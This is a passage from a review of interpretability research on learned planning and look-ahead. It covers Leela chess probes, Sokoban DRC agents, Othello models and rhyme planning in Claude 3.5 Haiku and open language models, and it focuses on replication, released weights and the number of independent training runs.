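Here h_y is the activations on square y, h_t is the activations on the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the third move lands. After layer 12, the guess was right in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% covers only the landing square, although the abstract describes the result as predicting the best move two turns ahead. A second probe predicts where the piece starts, but the paper gives no separate score for it.

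The probe is nonlinear, since it multiplies activations from two squares, but its 15% accuracy on the random network makes it unlikely that the probe itself does most of the computation. Simple chess features, such as the squares from which a piece could give check, might still predict the third move far better than a random network's activations do. Jenner and colleagues did not test this, so their baseline is not a floor like the one Garg calculated for Othello.

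### What the team released

Jenner and colleagues state in the required NeurIPS checklist that they released all the models and data they used. The instructions in the code repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, list the individual files and scripts.

| Material | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Main network | Finetuned weights; the Leela project publishes the original weights |
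| Comparison networks | Weights of the small network and of the random one |
| Puzzles | The filtered set and the unfiltered set |
| Filtering and corruption | Scripts that rebuild the puzzle set from the Lichess database |
| Patching, attention heads and figures | Scripts and notebooks |
| Probes | A training script; the instructions mention no trained probe weights |
| Finetuning | A short description in the paper; the instructions mention no code |

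This covers nearly everything needed to reproduce the published numbers, and the experiments take about a day on one fast graphics processor. The missing probe weights matter little, since anyone can retrain the probes. The finetuning is a bigger gap because outsiders would have to work out for themselves how to repeat it, although they can compare the finetuned network with the original.

Releasing the unfiltered puzzles and the small network was especially useful because it lets others choose test positions differently and see whether the result changes.

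### A dispute over which puzzles to use

In *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that all the evidence fits a network that has memorized multi-move patterns. Such a pattern would include the squares that pieces must be able to reach later, so the network would represent future moves without having a general method for working them out.

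After looking at the released code, the critic realized that the network's other output, its estimated chance of winning, could be used to test this idea. If the network plays the first move of a forced checkmate because it has found the mate, that estimate should also be high. The critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems and kept the 1,895 that used normal rules and had exactly one winning first move. The network chose that move in slightly more than half of them. Its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% in the mating problems it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30% in those it missed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what the critic expected from look-ahead.

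A co-author of the paper replied that these puzzles are probably so hard that the network often gets the first move right by luck, and that the team had used the small network to exclude such cases. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selects puzzles on which networks do badly. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. The co-author finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and the critic accepts that the results fit a mixture of pattern recognition and some look-ahead.

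The original finding concerns other positions, so the composed problems are weak evidence against it. They are stronger evidence that the finding does not extend to every puzzle in which the network chooses the right move.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same finetuned network to study moves further ahead. He reused the original filtered puzzles for lines of three and five moves and added 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines. The experiments took two days on one consumer graphics card.

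Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight-and-rook example, the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere, so he labels the pattern 112. If all three land on different squares, the label is 123. L12H12 was the most important head in the 112 puzzles, where patching it reduced the log odds by 0.73, but it had a weaker role in the other patterns. In 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 mattered more, and in 122 and 123 puzzles no single head had a strong effect. Even among the 112 puzzles, cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square did more damage when the line ended in checkmate.

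Jenner and colleagues had noticed part of this. Their appendix reports that when the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 entries of L12H12 does more damage than zeroing the single entry that seemed special. Because of the filter, such puzzles made up only 17% of their set, so they had little influence on the averages in the main text.

The evidence for moves further ahead is mixed. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in pattern 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth turn, probe accuracy was low but better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network considers moves up to the seventh, though the evidence for the seventh is much weaker than for the third. More interestingly, he finds that L12H12 seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs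 at moves one to three or later in the line. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism, but Cruz says he cannot tell whether it is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He used 609 puzzles that had two good first moves, and the network chose each move about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. He takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once.

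The result suggests that the network holds information about both lines, which the original study had not tested, but it does not show search. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, and these two moves have nearly all of the probability, so weakening one strengthens the other. The result would look the same if the network worked out each line separately and never compared them before its final output. Cruz's finding that L12H12 carries information within each line, but not between them, is consistent with this explanation.

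### Puzzles solved at an intermediate layer and then lost

All the puzzles in the original set were ones that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek changed that condition in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025; 2026 revision used here). They used a technique called the logit lens to see which move the network would choose after each layer. The technique switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the network's output step. They found that the right move was often the top choice at an intermediate layer but no longer the top choice at the end, and they call these cases "forgotten puzzles".

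Applying the original selection criteria again gave them 23,601 solved puzzles. Using the same difficulty criteria, they then found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final answer was wrong. For these, the network also had to give the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the correct first move had been played. By these counts, forgotten puzzles make up more than a quarter of the hard puzzles that the network solves at its final layer or an earlier one.

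Neither set was filtered for signs of look-ahead, and the tests could well have come out negative, because checking the top move at every layer gives many chances to find the right one by accident. The researchers reran the patching, attention and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an outsized effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% it reduced them more than zeroing all the other entries did. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

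Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in these puzzles, which is slightly too strong. The probe is wrong about twice as often as on solved puzzles. Probes on random networks also do worse, however, so the moves may be harder to predict. The patching and attention effects are somewhat smaller too. The researchers attribute this to the correct move's low starting probability, but log odds have no lower limit, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the same kind of look-ahead is clearly present in many puzzles that the network gets wrong. The preprint's original reason for leaving out failed puzzles was therefore mistaken.

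The researchers suspect that the network drops the right move because it has learned to prefer safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more and lose 129.

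This is good evidence that cautious play contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the intervention recovers a solution the network has already found, because the intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making the network play more boldly would improve its score even if there were no hidden solution to recover.

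### What one set of weights can establish

Two later studies reproduced the basic observations. They again found that the third move's landing square influences the first move and that L12H12 helps carry this information, and probes could again decode the third move. The checks are only partly independent. Sandmann and colleagues built on the original code, so an error in it could affect both the original study and theirs, and Cruz reused many of the same puzzles. The forgotten puzzles add the strongest evidence because they are new inputs on which the effects could have failed to appear.

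Follow-up work has narrowed the claim that the network looks ahead in hard puzzles. How it looks ahead depends on where the pieces land and whether checkmate is near, and the best-documented mechanism mainly serves one common pattern. Jenner and colleagues described representations of future moves as crucial to the network's output in certain positions. That remains true of the puzzles they selected, but in the forgotten puzzles the same representations make the right move more likely and the network still doesn't play it. A study that kept only solved puzzles could not have found this. Jenner and colleagues had published their selection criteria, so another team could change one and test the effect.

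Like the Othello reanalyses, all three studies analyze one trained network and cannot show what a network from a second training run would learn. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks but ran their causal tests only on this one. Repeating the look-ahead tests on those networks would be a next step that takes fairly little work, though the networks come from the same project and may share much of their training. The release also contains no checkpoints from earlier in training, so nobody can use it to find out when look-ahead appeared.

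The disagreement over patterns and algorithms is also hard to settle with weights that are already trained. The critic on LessWrong thinks a clear answer would need control over the training data or much better interpretability methods. Researchers could, for example, train a new network on data that leaves out one type of combination and see whether it still finds combinations of that type, much as the Othello team left out an opening move.

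## Retraining Sokoban agents and Othello models from scratch

The look-ahead tests in chess all used one trained network. In the puzzle game Sokoban, three teams have each trained agents with the same basic design, and two of those teams have looked for a plan inside them. A result that appears in several separately trained agents is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### An agent that behaves like a planner

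Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. They trained a network called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) with model-free reinforcement learning, which never gives the agent a model of the game's rules. Each layer stores its memory in grids called channels, with one number per square of the board, and updates each number from the same square and its eight neighbours. The version that later teams studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. The memory carries over between moves, so the agent can keep working on the same problem.

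Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, testing how the agent performed rather than looking for a plan in its activations. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from few examples and do better with more time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it had never seen. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by just 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 34% for an earlier agent with a built-in simulator. When the researchers restricted training to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one pass, the gap was 33.5 points.

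To test whether extra time helps, researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture does not change during those steps, so the agent gets more computation but no new information. Across five trained networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the success rate rose by about 5%. A network with simpler memory did not improve.

The strongest of this evidence is that the network improves when it waits, since there is no obvious reason why extra time would improve a memorised response. But none of the tests shows that the network represents future moves. A ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves, solved 96% of the same unseen levels. Rules of thumb learned from hundreds of thousands of puzzles can also generalise well.

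The team released its puzzles, the Boxoban levels, and both later teams used them. The paper describes the architecture and training settings in detail and links to videos and a playable demo. Its only links to code are for another game and a rival agent. It does not link to the DRC's training code or trained weights, so researchers who wanted to look inside a DRC had to train one.

### Rebuilding the agent from its description

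Taufeeque and colleagues report that replicating the 2019 results "proved challenging". Another team's DRC(3,3), trained earlier as a baseline for its own method, had learned considerably more slowly than the original and peaked at a lower level. Taufeeque and colleagues say they had more time for the replication because they were not developing a new training method. They trained five networks for each of three designs and compared their learning curves with the originals, which they extracted from the 2019 paper's PDF. The curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the originals, but the curve for DRC(1,1) was not. Their training was also less stable, a problem they left for future work.

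Guez and colleagues list about 2.04 million parameters for DRC(3,3), but the rebuilt network has 1.29 million, and nobody could tell from the paper alone whether the new network lacked a component. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote to the original team and confirmed that the two architectures are comparable in size and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. With released code, they could have checked this without writing to the original team.

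Another difference is that the 2019 agent saw the board as an image of 80 by 80 pixels, while the new one saw a single pixel per square. The 2019 paper also gives a penalty of 0.01 for each step and the 2024 paper gives 0.1, which could be a real change or another misprint. These differences make a failed replication harder to explain, as with DRC(1,1), but they make a successful one more informative because the result held despite them.

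Taufeeque and colleagues released their trained networks, code, probes and a set of optimal solutions to the levels, so later researchers could study a DRC without repeating two billion steps of training.

### Plans in two separately trained agents

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as many. Their agent received a symbolic description of the board instead of a picture. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The probes they used most took as input only the square's 32 activations in one layer.

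The training and test data came from separate sets of levels, which avoids the leakage that can occur when data is split by timestep. Linear probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than baseline probes of the same kind trained on the raw board, so the agent had computed something about its future moves that a linear probe could not get from the board.

For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

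| Successful interventions by Bush and colleagues | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, but their success rates varied widely. The standard deviations were above 30 percentage points, so some of the vectors must have sent the agent along the longer route in most levels. Because there are only two routes, almost any disturbance of the shorter one may be enough to make the agent take the other. The probe vectors still did much better at every layer. The 200 levels of each kind are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the test is less varied than one with 200 separate designs.

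The two teams' results roughly agree on box movements, where Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any alternative direction counted. Their results appear to conflict on the agent's own movements. Bush and colleagues succeeded at least 90% of the time in every layer, while Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more lenient count.

The methods differ enough to explain much of this. Bush and colleagues edited several squares in simple levels, repeated the edits over many steps and checked the route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in difficult levels and checked the agent's action. The probes' labels also differ, although the 2024 paper describes them as the same. Bush and colleagues' probe predicts the direction from which the agent will enter a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicts the direction in which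 it will leave.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried their probe on a simple level with two equally good paths, where it did determine which path the agent took. This suggests that the type of level matters more than any difference between the two networks. Outsiders can check this directly by using the released weights to apply both procedures to the same network.

### Extra time and walking in circles

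Extra thinking time also helped a network retrained from scratch. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps raised their network's success rate by 4.7 percentage points on medium-difficulty levels, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same network and gives the rates as 76.6% before and 81.3% after. On hard levels, the rate rose from 42.8% to 49.7%. The 2025 paper's introduction attributes the 4.7% gain to showing the network the first position ten times, which seems to combine the 2024 result with the ten-step test from 2019.

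Bush and colleagues followed this ability through training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million, measured how many more levels each one solved with five extra steps, and trained probes on each. The checkpoints with the most accurate probes also gained the most from extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to improve its plan, but both measures could also rise because the agent was getting better at the game. They found more direct evidence within the five extra steps, when a probe's predictions of the agent's later moves became steadily more accurate although the board had not changed. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network.

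The 2024 team also noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They suspected that circling gives the network time to compute a plan. When they forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

They then trained new agents that could choose to stand still, using three random seeds and a penalty for waiting that ranged from half the penalty for a move to the full penalty. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, the agents waited more, but the total number of steps they spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most circling serves to gain time. Analyzing one saved network could not have provided this evidence, because the experiment depends on changing the rewards used in training.

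### Reading the plan from the weights

The probes show that the activations contain a plan, but they don't show how the network constructs it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues investigated this by inspecting all 96 channels of the released DRC(3,3) by hand, 32 in each layer. They concluded that 59 represent future movements. In one of these "path channels", for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. Some channels mainly represent moves within about ten steps and others represent later ones. This lets the network store two pushes in different directions for the same square.

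To check the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies much more on long-term information in the path channels than on whatever the other channels store.

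They also edited the channels directly to make the agent choose a different action.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box movements (2024) | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for agent movements (2024) | 20.7% |

The 99.7% is little evidence of planning, since those channels hold the action the network is about to take. For box movements, the improvement over the probe is small. The new test also counts any alternative action, so it should be compared with the lenient 82.5%, and the reported uncertainties are about two percentage points on each side. The gain for agent movements is much larger. The researchers say that these channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they did not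 exclude the other cases. This may also partly explain the low score in 2024.

The most important advance is an account of how the plan forms. A convolutional network uses small grids of weights, called kernels, to determine how each square affects its neighbours. Some kernels process the picture and activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. Others extend these activations square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and do so more strongly in straight lines than around turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing it. If two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

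The researchers tested the erasing step in 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength after a neighbouring square turned negative, and then made the negative value positive. The plan stayed in place in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not separate those cases from the rest.

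The account leaves 21 channels without a clear function and cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Slight changes to an obstacle or to the agent's position sometimes alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

The paper also contains an inconsistency. The network often fails on very large levels because its plan fades with distance. According to the main text, multiplying certain kernels by 1.4 lets it solve a 40-by-40 level, but in the appendix the factor that works is 1.2, and the network gets stuck in a loop at 1.4. Because the weights are public, a reader can run the network with both values to see which one works.

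### Whether the network searches

Both teams agree that the agent has a plan that affects its moves and improves with more computation. They disagreed at first about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues say its method resembles "parallelized bidirectional search", because the plans they decoded grow from both ends and in several places at once. In some levels, the agent seems to consider a direct route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. They call this evidence qualitative, and it consists largely of example levels.

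Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2024, requiring the network to also compare the predicted outcomes of its plans. They trained probes to find the network's estimate of future reward. Probes that used the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, but the researchers thought they were probably counting the squares on the agent's planned path, a number that almost determines the reward. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation and showed no sign of separate values for different plans.

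The 2025 study showed that the network can hold two candidate plans at the same time and select one, which was one of the things the 2024 team had looked for and not found. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the path channels contain both routes at first, with similar activations. Within a few steps, the slightly stronger route suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

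It is less clear whether the network evaluates the routes. Each step reduces the reward, so an accurate evaluation would favour the shorter of two routes. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. When they started the network with each route two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. In this level, the network chose the route whose activation reached the target sooner or more strongly, whatever its total length. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, because they take less time to complete.

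By the 2024 definition, this is at most a crude form of search. The network generates alternatives and selects between them, but the quantity it uses to select is not a prediction of reward. The 2025 paper acknowledges these differences but still compares the path activations to an internal value function, and it claims that the agent has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence that plans compete is strong, but the broader claim depends on how loosely one uses the word "value", and the route-length test used a single constructed level.

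Shared weights made this progress possible. The 2024 and 2025 studies examined the same network, so the change in their conclusions cannot come from a difference between training runs. Other researchers could now measure, over many levels, whether the winning path is the one with the higher expected reward. To settle the claim by Bush and colleagues in the same way, they would need access to that agent, and the paper's main text does not mention releasing its weights. A network trained eight times longer on a different input might have learned a different method.

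### How many training runs support each claim

Repeated measurements on one network do not show how much networks differ. For example, Bush and colleagues report standard deviations across five probes of the same agent. The number of separately trained networks varies considerably from claim to claim.

| Claim about the DRC | Trained networks tested |
|---|---|
| Extra thinking time raises the success rate | Five by Guez and colleagues; one DRC(3,3) and one DRC(1,1) by Taufeeque and colleagues; one by Bush and colleagues |
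| A probe can read future box movements | One DRC(3,3) and one DRC(1,1) by Taufeeque and colleagues; one by Bush and colleagues |
| Editing the plan changes behaviour | One by each of the two later teams |
| Agents circle to gain time | One in detail; three seeds in the experiment with cheaper waiting |
| Path channels and kernels that extend plans exist | Five by Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Negative values erase blocked paths | One |

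Both later teams also tested other network designs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on their ResNet and reached an F1 score of 84.5, close to the 86.4 for DRC(3,3). The ResNet recomputes its plan on every move and cannot use extra thinking steps, so a network can contain a plan and still fail one of the behavioural tests from 2019. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, in other DRC variants and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man.

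The 2025 team made the only detailed comparison across seeds. It examined four more DRC(3,3) networks and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted later moves. The five networks had between 28 and 38 planning channels. Four had five long-term channels each, and the other had two. Some of this variation may come from the labelling method, which had an F1 score of only 73.7 against the manual labels for box and agent channels in the original network.

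The kernels that extend plans looked similar in all five networks. The evidence for competition between directions is less uniform than the main text implies. The researchers say there that they found the mechanism in all four additional networks, but in the appendix they write that "most networks" show the typical pattern. They checked these networks by reading channels and weights and do not report repeating the interventions, so the causal evidence still comes from the original network.

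Finding a structure in four out of four new training runs leaves considerable uncertainty about other runs. If a fraction p of all runs produces the structure, the chance of this result is p⁴, which is below 5% only if p is below about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with the structure being absent from up to half of all runs. The original network does not count as a fifth test, because the researchers discovered the structure there. When a claim rests on a single network, the data put almost no limit on how unusual that network might be.

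The teams are also less independent than a reader might assume from their separate agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a co-author of all three later papers, and both teams used similar probes, parts of which Taufeeque and colleagues adapted from Bush and colleagues. Separate training runs protect against an accident of training, but less against an error in a shared method. The analysis of the weights helps here because it doesn't use a probe to find the plan.

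### Othello models trained by other teams

The reanalyses of the released Othello checkpoint left open whether other networks represent the board linearly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, studied smaller models trained on the same task. They also found a linear representation of the two players' discs that influences the predicted moves, and reported that its role depends on layer depth and model size.

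Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2. They conclude that all seven learn the layout of the board and that their learned features are highly similar. This extends the claim beyond one checkpoint and one architecture, so the 2022 result is unlikely to have been an accident of its training run.

Agreement between different designs doesn't measure variation between seeds. If one of seven designs had failed to learn the board, researchers couldn't tell from a single run whether the design or the seed was responsible. Running each design several times with different seeds would separate the two. The Othello models are small enough to train repeatedly, and researchers can generate as much training data as they need from the rules of the game.

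## Testing a closed model's rhyme planning on open models

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhymes in its poems. They read the model's activations with a purpose-built tool, which the company has kept private. Nobody outside Anthropic can download the model's weights or retrain it from scratch, as other teams did with the Othello models. Other researchers have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

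### The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It could improvise a rhyme, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could pick a candidate word before starting the line and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find improvisation. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced what had made "rabbit" likely, they found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

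They found these representations with a cross-layer transcoder. In a language model, attention heads copy information between tokens, and components called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. A single neuron in an MLP usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP using many more units, called features, with only a few active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word.

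In symbols, a transcoder turns the MLP's input h into feature activations z, and turns those into an imitation y of the MLP's output:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

y = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b so that y is close to the real output while most entries of z are zero. The encoder, W_enc, determines what activates a feature, and the decoder, W_dec, determines what an active feature adds to the network's activations.

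In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders that imitate the MLP of a single layer. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's companion paper on its method, uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The transcoder let Lindsey and colleagues graph which features had contributed to a given word. Because the transcoder imitates Haiku imperfectly, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples "existence proofs", meaning the mechanism operates in those cases and perhaps not in others.

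For the carrot poem, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token position in the prompt, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to approach "habit" with a different phrase. This influence on earlier words is the best evidence against pure improvisation, because a rhyme chosen at the last moment could not affect the words before it.

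They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The effect is large, because a poem on another subject would almost never end in "green" without the injection. The 70% figure probably covers 50 trials, two for each poem, since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so readers can't tell whether the researchers accepted words with a similar meaning or printed the wrong example.

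Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may lack features for some words, or Haiku may not always plan. The 70% result can't settle which, because it shows that Haiku uses a word the experimenters have placed at the line break but gives little evidence of how often Haiku places one there itself.

Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so readers can look up which features were active in the examples and judge whether the labels fit, but they cannot enter a new poem or repeat an intervention.

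### Changing the rhyme in open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen was also a core contributor to the Haiku paper, so this check is not fully independent, but the code, data and transcoders (each of which imitates one layer's MLP) are public.

The researchers say a model is planning if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and also causes it to write words that lead up to that word or concept (backward planning). Their simplest test was to have models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has planned "accountant" should write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off features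 for the planned word, models that had succeeded did worse at producing "an". Multiplying the features by five helped models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These results show planning only one word ahead.

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. To change the rhyme, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added features for a new sound at seven times their usual strength. They did this at the end of the first line, but the main text doesn't specify whether that means the last word or the line break. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention.

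The models mostly failed the test for backward planning. The researchers removed the last word from lines written under the intervention and had the model complete them, still under the intervention. If those lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found it more easily than after the original lines, but it did equally well with both. The models instead seem to look up the rhyme near the end of the second line, when certain features direct attention back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for a specific word is sometimes active slightly earlier, for example before the phrase "in the night", so that model may plan short phrases.

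Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, wanted a method cheap enough to use on many models. They tested 23, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The project's page on the funding site Manifund gives the cost of computing as 600 to 800 dollars. They used no transcoder. For each rhyme, such as words that sound like "brick" or "pain", they averaged the activations at one position over 85 lines. They then steered the model towards a new rhyme by adding this vector at the same position in other poems:

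steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Doing it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers also compared individual features in two models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is due. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the same rhyme, but it isn't active on line breaks. The comparison covers only one feature in each model, but it agrees with the steering results, since the rhyme in Llama 3.1 8B cannot be steered from the line break.

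Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models. Steering at the last word is weak evidence for that, because a model that improvises its rhyme at the end of the line also relies on a representation of the word it has to rhyme with. An intervention that changes this representation will change that model's rhyme too.

Their test of the words before the rhyme is better evidence. They removed the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. When the second line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the model chose the new rhyme at similar rates. The wording of the second line must therefore have helped prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's largely negative result came from a different comparison,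 in which the intervention kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, and this could hide a small contribution from the wording.

The Haiku claim is about particular words, and the open models did less well on those. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma at the line break toward one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. At the line break, these models may represent a rhyme sound more often than a specific word.

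Maar and colleagues also overstate slightly when they say that the Haiku study doesn't analyse activations on the last word of the first line. The study's graph includes features on that word, but when the researchers tested interventions at different positions in the prompt, they changed only features for planned words. Changing the rhyme sound at the last word might also redirect Haiku's rhyme, as it did in the 23 open models that Maar and colleagues steered.

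### Readable information without a causal effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information that researchers can read at a position from information that affects the output. They say a position has a planning-compatible representation if a probe predicts the coming rhyme much better there than elsewhere. They call it a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a run with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

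The researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the line break predicted the final word clearly better than a probe on the first word of the second line. Within Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. The largest model in each family would seem to plan at the line break if judged by probes alone.

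But a probe could succeed there just because attention had copied the sound of the previous word, even if the model never used the copy. Ma and Rui therefore patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt had a line ending in "fright" and the other had the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs, with 20 completions for each.

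| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

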